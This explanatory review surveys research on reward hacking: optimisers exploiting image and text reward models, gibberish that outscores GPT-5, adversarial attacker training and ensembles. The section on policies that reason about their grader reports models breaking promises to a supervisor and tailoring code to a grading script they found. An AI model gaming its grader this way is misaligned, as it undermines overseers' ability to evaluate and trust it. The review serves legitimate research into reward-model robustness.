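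MIRA therefore adds a penalty intended to limit how far the distribution of pictures drifts. An exact KL divergence would take too much computation, so the penalty compares the size of the network's denoising corrections under the original noise and under the optimised noise. Over 50 rounds of optimisation, this measure grew substantially for ordinary noise optimisation and stayed near zero for MIRA. MIRA's low score is partly by construction, because it penalises the same measure. The measure can also miss drift, because two sets of corrections can have the same size and still produce different pictures.

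Zhai and colleagues got a similar result from an independent check using CMMD, which measures the distance between two collections of pictures. The distance between the optimised pictures and 900 from unmodified Stable Diffusion was 0.281 for ordinary noise optimisation and 0.063 for MIRA.

MIRA drifted less, but it also increased the reward much less. It raised the aesthetic score by 0.28 points in five minutes, while best-of-50 gained more than twice as much in under two minutes. A fairer test would compare drift at the same aesthetic score, for example by stopping ordinary noise optimisation early. Zhai and colleagues also use a schematic diagram to present best-of-n as less prone to reward hacking than noise optimisation, but they measured drift only for the two forms of noise optimisation.

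Ordinary noise optimisation also reached higher scores when the sampler used more denoising steps, while MIRA's scores stayed nearly flat. Zhai and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of reward hacking. But extra steps also give the search more noise to adjust, which could raise the score whether or not the pictures get worse.

### Removing the noise with a stand-in reward

Li and colleagues got the high-frequency noise from ImageReward during pathwise fine-tuning. They were training a fast generator to make pictures in two to four steps by imitating a slower one, and they added the reward to the training objective. The fast generator can produce a whole picture in one step, so the gradient only had to pass through the decoder and that one step. Exploding gradients from long chains of denoising steps therefore cannot explain the noise.

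With a second reward model between the generator and ImageReward, the noise disappeared. The second model stands in for ImageReward and scores the compressed image, before the decoder turns it into pixels. It starts with CLIP's text encoder and a new image encoder trained in the same way as CLIP's.

In each round of training, ImageReward scores three pictures: a real one from the training data, one from the current generator and one from a slowly updated copy of the generator. For each pair, the scores give a probability of preferring one picture to the other, and training adjusts the stand-in to give similar probabilities. Meanwhile, the generator follows the stand-in's gradient. ImageReward supplies only scores, as it would for policy-gradient training, so it does not have to be differentiable.

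Several features of this arrangement could have removed the noise. The generator no longer receives ImageReward's gradient in pixel space, which may favour such noise. The stand-in doesn't take pixels as input, so it may be less sensitive to fine patterns. It also keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures, so if the generator finds something that the stand-in scores too highly but ImageReward does not, the next comparisons can correct the stand-in. One way to separate these explanations would be to test a stand-in that takes pixels as input but is updated in the same way, and another that takes the compressed version but stays fixed.

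Continually correcting the stand-in cannot fix errors in ImageReward itself. If ImageReward overrates garish colours, the stand-in will learn to overrate them too. The method should therefore help most with errors that an optimiser would find only by following ImageReward's gradient, and less with errors that affect its scores for ordinary pictures from the generator.

Pathwise gradients did not always make the pictures worse. When Li and colleagues used a reward model they considered good, people preferred the fast generator's two-step pictures to the slower generator's 50-step ones.

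### Changing only the optimiser

Tighkhorshid and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the optimiser. Their method, ReDiF, also trains a fast generator to imitate a slow one, but its only objective is a reward for how similar the fast generator's picture is to the one the slow generator makes from the same noise and prompt. One version of the reward measures similarity with CLIP alone, and the other averages the similarity scores from CLIP and three other image networks. For each version, the team trained one set of generators with policy gradients (PPO) and another with pathwise gradients, using the same starting weights, prompts and number of training epochs.

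The main measure of quality was FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. The fast generator took 8 steps instead of 256 on ImageNet-64, a set of small pictures, and 5 instead of 50 on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across training runs.

| Data and reward | Before training | Policy gradients | Pathwise gradients |
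|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 35.04 | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 35.04 | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.45 | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

Policy gradients did better than pathwise gradients in all four comparisons. The evidence is strongest on COCO, where pathwise training with CLIP did not improve FID. On ImageNet-64 with four networks, the difference of 1.16 is smaller than the variation between policy-gradient runs. The learning rates also differed on ImageNet-64 (0.0003 for policy gradients and 0.0001 for pathwise gradients), but not on COCO. The policy-gradient runs on COCO used no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain their advantage there.

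The optimisers' gradient estimates would agree on average under identical conditions, but the conditions differed. Pathwise training used a sampler without added noise and, to save memory, passed the gradient through only some of the denoising steps. It is unclear which way this biased the comparison. Clark and colleagues got higher rewards when they passed the gradient through fewer steps, but imitating another generator's picture may depend more on the early steps, which fix the composition.

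Training speed may also affect the comparison. Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose the length of training by monitoring FID, then compared every method after that same length. If pathwise gradients raise the reward much faster, as they did with DRaFT, their best pictures could have come earlier. It is also possible that pathwise training needed longer. Plotting FID against reward for both optimisers would distinguish these cases.

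The similarity reward is unusual because a picture identical to the slow generator's gets the highest possible score, and that picture is usually good. A reward for beauty has no such target picture, so the best way to increase it may be to produce unnatural pictures. Results with the similarity reward may therefore understate how badly either optimiser would behave with a learned model of human preferences.

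Even with this anchor, policy-gradient training eventually exploited the reward. Training on COCO normally stopped after 20 epochs. When one run continued to 50, the images stayed stable for a few more epochs and then deteriorated. By epoch 35 they had structured artefacts that the reward did not penalise.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues attribute this to changes that the image networks cannot detect. A 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 numbers. If a network summarises it in 768 features, there are at least 11,520 independent directions in which the picture can drift slightly without changing those features, and hence the reward. The reward's gradient has no component in these directions, so the drift would have to come from noise in the training updates or from side effects of changing shared weights. This failure therefore differs from ImageReward's high-frequency noise, which evidently came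 from following the gradient itself.

The number of weights trained also affected the outcome. Most runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues instead trained the whole generator, with looser clipping of the updates, FID was 29.78, compared with 20.01 for the small set. One of the two runs also lost much of the variety in its images. With tighter clipping, the whole generator's average FID improved to 22.22, but its two runs still differed by almost 7 points. The choice of which weights to train can therefore make a larger difference than the choice of optimiser did on ImageNet-64.

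### Different searches, similar failures

Some rewards lead different search methods to much the same result. For example, if a reward favours pictures that compress well as JPEG files, the easiest way to score highly is to remove detail.

- With policy gradients, Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a reward for small files to their similarity reward. The pictures lost fine detail and moved toward large areas of dark, nearly constant colour.
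- With pathwise fine-tuning, Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures that changed little when compressed, using a differentiable version of JPEG. The backgrounds became plain and uniform, and the objects in front of them became simpler.
- With noise optimisation, Zhai and colleagues asked for a blue pig and a yellow rabbit. After 50 steps, the pictures were nearly blank.

The rewards were not identical and the generators differed, so the severity of the failures cannot be compared. But the images lost detail each time, probably because removing almost any detail raises the reward slightly. A policy's random samples vary in detail, so policy gradients can reinforce the plainer ones, and the gradient of the reward also points towards less detail.

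An image's file size changes only in whole bytes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A pathwise method therefore needs a differentiable substitute, while best-of-n and policy gradients can use the file size directly. Knowing exactly how such a reward is computed gives a pathwise method no advantage over sampling.

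## Gradient access, starting distribution or search effort: what decides which failures are found

Unlike best-of-n sampling and policy gradients, gradient ascent on the inputs uses the gradient of the reward model's score. This could explain why it leaves natural data so readily, but the three methods also differ in where they start and how much they search. A few experiments help to separate these properties, and three of them paired the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same Skywork reward model.

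### Gibberish found without gradients

Zhang and colleagues found their high-scoring gibberish using ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty. Each update sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts. A fixed mapping replaced the tokens in each response before the reward model scored it, and GRPO assigned that score to the tokens the policy had originally written.

Besides the random permutation of the vocabulary, the researchers tried an identity mapping. They took a policy from a different model family, whose vocabulary numbers its tokens differently, and looked up the policy's token numbers unchanged in the reward model's vocabulary.

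The attacks targeted two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The table gives the average score for each kind of text and the share of responses that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama reward model | Above GPT-5 | Qwen reward model | Above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
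| Identity mapping, after training | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation, after training | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The mapping alone does not explain these scores. Before training, the permuted responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama reward model, well below random tokens, and training raised the average by 62 points. The training prompts came from real chatbot conversations and the 100 test prompts from a separate benchmark, so the policy had learned gibberish that scores well even on prompts it was not trained on.

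A permutation is one-to-one, so the altered policy can still produce practically any text that the original could. But one kind of gibberish becomes common, and English becomes as rare as gibberish used to be. The permutation therefore changes the starting distribution while leaving the reward model, the algorithm and the set of possible outputs almost unchanged.

The permutation also leaves KL divergences unchanged, because it relabels the outputs without changing their probabilities. If training moves the original policy by 50 nats, it moves the permuted policy by 50 nats too. A KL penalty measured from the permuted starting policy would therefore not pull the text back toward English, since the penalty favours natural text only if the initial policy writes it.

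Starting from gibberish was not enough by itself to reach high scores. For each test prompt, Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings, and the best of the eight averaged −2.33. This suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 among random strings for the same prompt. If the scores were normally distributed, the GPT-5 average would be about 27 standard deviations above the random-string average, too far to reach with any practical number of random draws. Policy-gradient training reached it because each update built on the best samples so far.

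Best-of-n might have done better sampling from the permuted policy than from random tokens. Even before training, 9 of that policy's 800 responses scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, perhaps because GPT-5's answers scored poorly on those prompts. Running best-of-n from the untrained policy would show how much of the final result depended on repeated updates.

For the identity mapping, Zhang and colleagues also scored truncated versions of the trained policy's responses. The average score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers for versions of up to 1,792 tokens. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it from about 7 points to more than 30. They interpret this as evidence that the reward model responds to the length of the pattern. The increase might instead come from the ending alone, which they could check by scoring only the last 256 tokens. In either case, training scored only complete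 responses, so it did not optimise the shorter versions to score well.

The experiment's main weakness is that it lacks a control run with the same training and no mapping. The contrast with natural text therefore relies on other training runs, including attacks that researchers deliberately kept in natural language. The mapping may also affect how learning spreads, because an update that makes one English word more likely often does the same for related words, and after a permutation those words stand for unrelated tokens. Neither point undermines the finding that scores alone can lead a search off the manifold.

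### Gradients that stay near natural text

The other two experiments with this policy and reward model did use gradients, with opposite results.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested an existing method called SEA, which starts from the policy's own answer and follows the reward gradient to change the logits, the numbers that determine each token's probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the helpfulness of SEA's answers at 7.34, compared with 8.03 for unoptimised answers and 8.67 for best-of-64. On all four of their other tests, which covered safety and reasoning, SEA did better than no optimisation but worse than best-of-64. Lin and Zhang report that SEA often produces incoherent text, even though it has the policy tidy up the result, so starting a gradient search from natural text does not guarantee that the text stays natural.

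Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, followed the gradient of a different objective:

r(y) + β ln π₀(y)

The second term is the log-probability of the text under the initial policy, so it penalises improbable text. (They put the weight on the reward instead, which is equivalent.) Their method also limits the gradient's influence. It adjusts the logits of a complete answer but uses them to sample only the next token, and the policy then generates the rest. If the new answer doesn't score higher than the old one, the method restores the original token.

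On MATH-500, this method got 55.8% of problems right, compared with 52.2% for best-of-8 and 40.6% for the policy's single most likely answers. The search was fairly light, with at most eight complete answers per problem, so overoptimisation might still appear with more search. But the result shows that this reward model's gradient can improve real performance, even though the same reward model gives very high scores to gibberish.

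The log-probability term would also have prevented the damage in the two-number Gaussian model, where plain gradient ascent led to a gold reward of about −50. With β at about 0.31, the total slope is 1 − βu in the data direction and 1 − 10,000βv in the off-data direction. The search stops where both slopes are zero, at u = 3.24 and v = 0.0003, with the same gold reward as best-of-1,000.

Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a gradient search starts from the initial policy's samples and adds the right amount of random noise to every step, the distribution of its results approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In that limit, gradient search and KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce the same failures at the same rates. The proof treats text as continuous and lets the search run indefinitely, whereas the actual method takes a limited number of steps. Still, the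 result suggests that gradient search moves away from natural text because it has no constraint keeping it close, rather than because it uses gradients.

Lin and Zhang's method keeps the search near natural text without a log-probability term. It uses the gradient to choose single tokens and inserts them only where the policy's next-token prediction is uncertain. The policy then generates several continuations, and the method uses the reward model to select the best one. They report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods.

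### What a fluency penalty lets through

None of these studies lists the failures that a gradient search finds when the text it produces must be fluent. The most detailed examples come from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, so their results concern that model's internals and not a reward model.

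They began with 12 random tokens and used a gradient-guided token search to maximise

activation − λ × (average surprise per token)

where the surprise of a token is minus the log of its probability, given the tokens before it. No single λ suits every neuron, so the method keeps eight texts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. The result is a range of texts, from fairly natural ones with moderate activations to gibberish with very high ones.

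One neuron responded to phrases that introduce examples. The search found ordinary triggers such as "for example", misspellings such as "exmaple", and redundant combinations such as "i.e. for example", which people rarely write. Typical 12-token snippets of Pythia's training data have an average surprise of 3.7 nats per token. With text only slightly more surprising, at about 4 nats per token, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 points higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of that data. The highest activation, about 10 points, came from much more surprising text, at 8.2 nats per token.

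Misspellings and doubled phrases are unusual but readable. If reward models have similar triggers, a fluency-constrained search could find them even when they are too rare for best-of-n to sample. A single run that finds nothing would still be weak evidence of safety, because the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the same neuron.

Thompson and colleagues also compared the gradient search with a simple scan of real text, this time targeting random directions in the model's internal activity. With no limit on how surprising the text could be, the gradient search did best. When they limited surprise to 6 nats per token, scanning 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better. For these targets, the gradient search's advantage was almost entirely in text that people would not write.

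The search began with random tokens and still reached fairly natural text, so a fluency penalty can outweigh the starting point. Applying the penalty late may help. *ADAPT* (2026), a newer method for the same task, uses strong fluency penalties only in later rounds, which leaves the early search freer to explore.

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, used a similar two-stage search on something closer to a reward model. Their scorer had learned from human judgements of translations to predict how hard a text is to translate. Maximising its predictions without restrictions produced nonsense, so they started from real sentences and included a grammar score in the objective, then ran a second search for fluency. One news sentence became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The predicted difficulty rose from 53% to 71%.

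The new texts were harder to translate. An automatic measure of translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for paraphrases of the original texts, and human raters also found the translations worse. The raters judged the texts somewhat less natural than the alternatives but still reasonably grammatical. The constrained search mostly found text whose high score was correct, while the unconstrained search found text that was hard to translate only because it made no sense. Keeping a search near natural data can therefore change whether a high score is an error, as well as what the error looks like.

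### How far effort can replace a better start

An experiment on image classifiers shows how the starting distribution affects searches that use only scores. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for pictures that AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, would label with high confidence. They used two forms of simulated evolution, which randomly change a picture and keep the changes that raise the network's confidence.

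Pixel evolution started from random noise, changed each pixel separately, and produced pictures that looked like television static. Pattern evolution changed a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Its pictures were also unrecognisable to anyone who didn't know the label, but many contained a hint of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

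The researchers also ran gradient ascent from the average training picture with a little added noise. It reached 99.99% confidence with a third kind of mostly unrecognisable picture. A penalty on large pixel values made the pictures easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

Neither form of evolution used gradients, so the difference between static and patterns came from how each method represented and altered images. Running the search for longer did not make up for a poor representation. Pixel evolution reached a median confidence of 21.6% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, while pattern evolution reached 88.1% after 5,000.

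On small black-and-white pictures of digits, by contrast, pixel evolution reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. Each digit image has 784 pixel values, while a picture for AlexNet has 196,608. The two classifiers also differed in other ways, but the result fits the earlier finding that random changes become less efficient as the number of dimensions grows.

Pattern evolution could have produced recognisable pictures. On a public website, people had bred images with the same kind of picture-drawing network by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet often labelled these images sensibly. When the classifier's confidence replaced human choice, recognisability no longer affected which pictures survived. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures and did not set out to fool the network.

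For best-of-n, a simple calculation shows why extra effort achieves so little. If the policy stays the same, the kth draw is the best so far with probability 1/k. The expected number of times a draw sets a new record, counting the first, is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of draws that improve on the best so far, counting the first, is 2.7 for 8 independent draws, 7.5 for 1,000 and 14.4 for a million. With eight draws, 66% of the candidates on average fail to improve on the best so far.

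Wang and colleagues measured this rate for three policies. It was 66–67% without gradients, as expected, and fell to 29–40% with gradient-guided proposals. The gradient therefore saved effort by making each attempt more likely to raise the score, whether or not the answer improved.

Policy-gradient training avoids the 1/k rule by changing the distribution it samples from. But its first samples must still include something worth reinforcing, which is why the starting distribution had such a large effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A search that follows the input gradient doesn't need such samples, so it can move toward an output that the initial policy would never have produced, as long as the score keeps rising along the way.

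### Policies that reason about their grader

The searches described so far get information about the reward model only from its scores or gradients. A capable policy may also predict what its grader rewards and write to match. It could then produce exploits that blind sampling would almost never generate.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how such beliefs affect behaviour. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the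 copies could not imitate an example.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed for its coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More reinforcement learning evidently made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader preferred. Tests with neutral coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, also supported this. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew on average over the training run, while its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less. Training a model to cheat on its tasks had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b,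 an openly available OpenAI model, it increased the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added unrelated text-processing code to its answer because the script checked for it. Random variation would almost never add that particular code to an answer to that task. For a learned reward model, the equivalent might be the exploit described earlier that combines 20 stylistic quirks, which blind sampling would produce once in 10²⁰ draws. A policy that correctly predicted that the reward model rewards all 20 could include them in its first answer.

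Even false beliefs can influence what a policy proposes. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Højmark and colleagues note that models with such beliefs act on them. If training continued with a real reward model, the scores would tend to weaken habits based on false beliefs and reinforce those based on true ones.

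This evidence does not show that a policy can discover unknown errors in a learned reward model by reasoning. Højmark and colleagues supplied the policy's beliefs themselves, and the grader they described was an automatic one for code. In practice, a policy would have to get its beliefs from earlier training, published research or the grader itself. Since a language model would work out these exploits in words, most would probably be readable. But a model that had read that some meaningless string scores well could also copy it on purpose, even if ordinary sampling would almost never produce it.

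### Search signal against starting distribution

A search near natural text has plenty of errors to find. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. These measurements involved no optimiser, so the table below leaves them out.

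The table arranges the failures by what the search could use and where it started. "Empty" marks combinations that none of the experiments described here tested on a reward model. Where the only evidence comes from another kind of network, the table names that network.

| What the search uses | Start in natural text or pictures | Start elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with a fixed policy (best-of-n) | Faulty calculations, invented facts, unrequested details | No high scores from the best of eight random strings (Zhang and colleagues); larger n empty |
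| Scores, with repeated updates | Long or repetitive answers, stock opening phrases, garish pictures | Gibberish that outscores GPT-5 (Zhang and colleagues); static in an image classifier (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Scores and beliefs about the grader | Empty for learned reward models; broken promises in coding tasks (Højmark and colleagues) | Empty |
| Gradients, held near natural data | Better maths answers, with no list of failures (Wang and colleagues); text that is truly hard to translate, from a difficulty scorer (Kalikman and colleagues) | Empty for reward models; misspellings and doubled phrases for a neuron (Thompson and colleagues) |
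| Gradients, with little or nothing to hold them there | Incoherent answers (Lin and Zhang); a sensible reply that became ungrammatical (Christian and colleagues) | Ungrammatical enthusiasm from a row of x's (Christian and colleagues); noise in CLIP (Salvatore and colleagues) |

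## Testing and repairing a reward model when the optimiser can change

After a search exposes a failure, developers can retrain the reward model on examples of it, or combine several reward models so that one model's mistake counts for less. They then have to search again to find out whether the repair worked. A reward model that passes this test with one optimiser can still fail with another.

### Perfect ranking can still make training slow

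If a reward model has perfect accuracy, meaning that it ranks every answer correctly, best-of-n sampling will always select the best of the n draws. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a reward model can still work very poorly for training with policy gradients.

Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores among the policy's own answers to a prompt. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, the advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

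Suppose a policy with one logit for each answer gives a good and a bad answer equally often. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the time it takes to raise the good answer's share to 90% is inversely proportional to the gap between their scores. Shrinking the gap from 1 point to 0.01 makes training take 100 times as long, but best-of-n still picks the same answers. The general theorem for language models is weaker, implying that the minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, or about 22-fold here. GRPO would remove the difference in training time in this example by rescaling the advantages. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which does not rescale them, but they report that the theory's implications also held with GRPO.

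In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They made five proxies by varying the share of training comparisons that used the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept its ranking but gave answers scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the proxies and the two perfectly accurate rewards, the gold reward and its modified version, after the researchers put all scores on the same scale.

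| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, less separated | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

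Training on the gold reward with less separated scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy even worked better than the unmodified gold reward. Across the reward models, the increase in gold reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the researchers tested only a handful and had built one of them to be accurate and slow.

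The proxies' advantage was also temporary. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model may be slow, but the optimal policy under a KL penalty cannot have a lower average gold reward than the initial policy. The optimal policy favours higher-scoring answers, and these are also the better answers when the ranking is perfect.

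A nearly perfect ranking does not give this protection. In the earlier example, where a worthless output turns up once in 1,000 draws and outscores everything else, the reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-1,000 does worse than a single draw.

It also matters which outputs the reward model ranks correctly. If it is right about everything the initial policy could realistically produce but wrong elsewhere, best-of-n from that policy is still safe. Policy-gradient training becomes less safe as the policy moves away from those outputs, and gradient ascent on the inputs can move outside them within a few steps. If the reward model ranked all possible inputs correctly, none of the three searches could raise an output's score without improving the output, although gradient ascent might still stall where the slope is flat.

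### What a benchmark score can predict

Public benchmarks give each reward model one score, regardless of which policy or optimiser will use it. Razin and colleagues tested this practice by training several language models with each of four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied by language model and was not always the most accurate. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in gold reward.

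*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with new human-written prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version, and the researchers report that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the reward model has to pick the best of four answers, drawn from several language models, in 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases, and the other 102 deal with ties.

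In the benchmark, a reward model picks the best of four answers. This is the same operation as best-of-4 sampling, except that the answers do not all come from one policy. The benchmark therefore tests a reward model more directly for selecting answers than for training a policy. Two reward models that rank all the answers identically get the same score, even if one gives a policy's answers rewards that are too close together to train the policy efficiently.

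The benchmark is also too small to reveal rare errors. Its cases with four answers contain 7,052 answers in total, so if a reward model badly overrated one answer in 100,000, the chance that even one such answer appeared there would be about 7%. Training with policy gradients could still find the error and lead the policy to produce such answers often. A high correlation between benchmark scores and later performance describes the average pattern across many reward models, so any one of them could still have a serious weakness, as the gibberish that fooled the top-ranked Skywork model showed.

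### Ensembles under selection and reinforcement learning

One way to repair a reward model without knowing its errors is to train several and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues combined their five reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores

Suppose that four of the models give an answer 2 points and the fifth wrongly gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2 and, with λ = 0.5, the third method gives 1. A second answer that gets 2.5 points from every model scores 2.5 by all three methods. Only the mean ranks the overrated answer above the one that the models agree on.

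With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws when they used either of the cautious methods. They did see it with the mean when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. All three methods improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty as well to eliminate it. A developer who tested the ensemble only with best-of-n would have concluded that the ensemble alone was enough to eliminate overoptimisation, which was not true with PPO.

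Errors that the five models share may explain the difference. Suppose each model overrates 1% of the policy's outputs. If the errors are independent, all five models overrate only one output in ten billion, and a best-of-12,500 search would include such an output about once in 800,000 searches. If the models also share an error that affects one output in ten million, best-of-12,500 would still include an affected output in only about 0.1% of searches. PPO could reach the same error gradually if milder versions of it also raised all five scores, and the ensemble would not flag the error because the five scores would agree.

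Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found direct evidence that reward models share errors. They tested ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in reranking, which selects among sampled answers. Many errors were not shared, since optimising a policy for one reward model often failed to raise the policy's score on another trained on the same data, and ensembles did better than single models. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, like Coste and colleagues'. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not stop some kinds of reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

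Later work has looked for ensembles that need less computation or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including a single shared network with multiple scoring layers and reward models whose weights are averaged into one. Sharing a network saves computation but probably gives the members more errors in common. Razin and colleagues point out another benefit of ensembles: several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's answers nearly the same score.

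An ensemble might protect much less against an optimiser that uses input gradients, because anyone with the weights can differentiate the combined score and climb it. Crawford and colleagues' results with image classifiers suggest that an ensemble of copies would resist most very small alterations but hardly any large ones. Gradient ascent with no limit on the size of alterations could therefore search for inputs that every member overrates. Neither Coste and colleagues' experiments nor those that Eisenstein and colleagues describe tested this.

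### An attacker trained to find disagreement

Instead of waiting for ordinary training to go wrong, developers can train a policy specifically to find errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version of this Adv-RM. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and learns by reinforcement learning with two reward models, the target and a second one for comparison. Its reward for an answer y is

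r₁(y) − λ r₂(y), if r₁(y) is above a threshold

r₁(y) − C, otherwise

where r₁ is the target's score and r₂ is the second model's. The threshold is the target's average score for the initial policy's answers to the same prompt, and C is large enough to make the second case always worse. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that the second model strongly dislikes. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21 points. An answer that scores 2 with both earns −18.

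Both parts of this reward mattered. In a synthetic test with a gold reward model, an attack counted as a success if the target scored the answer above the average for ordinary answers while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. The full method succeeded on 93% of the training prompts. Success fell to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models and to zero without the threshold.

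Bukharin and colleagues compared the attacker with a policy that they overtrained on the target reward model, using three times as many steps as gave the best results. On test prompts, the attacker always met the standard for a successful attack, while the overtrained policy met it only 1.3% of the time. Its answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Both searches used reinforcement learning to seek high scores from the same reward model, but with different objectives. A reward model that passes a test with ordinary training can therefore still fail against another optimiser, even one that also uses reinforcement learning.

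The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The table shows how often human judges confirmed a success, meaning that the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one and the judges did not.

| Target | Overtrained policy | Adv-RM attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
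| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model rewarded answers without punctuation. Language models were unreliable judges of these attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Llama 405B agreed in only 24% of cases that the attack had worked, perhaps because the attacks also worked on it.

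Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. This is weak evidence that most errors are specific to one network, because the attacker's objective rewards finding such errors and gives little or no reward for an answer that both reward models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors that all the reward models share. Ensembles also fail to catch these errors, so using both methods would still miss them.

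### What retraining repaired

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the model had scored above average. They labelled the ordinary answer as preferred without asking people to compare the two, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

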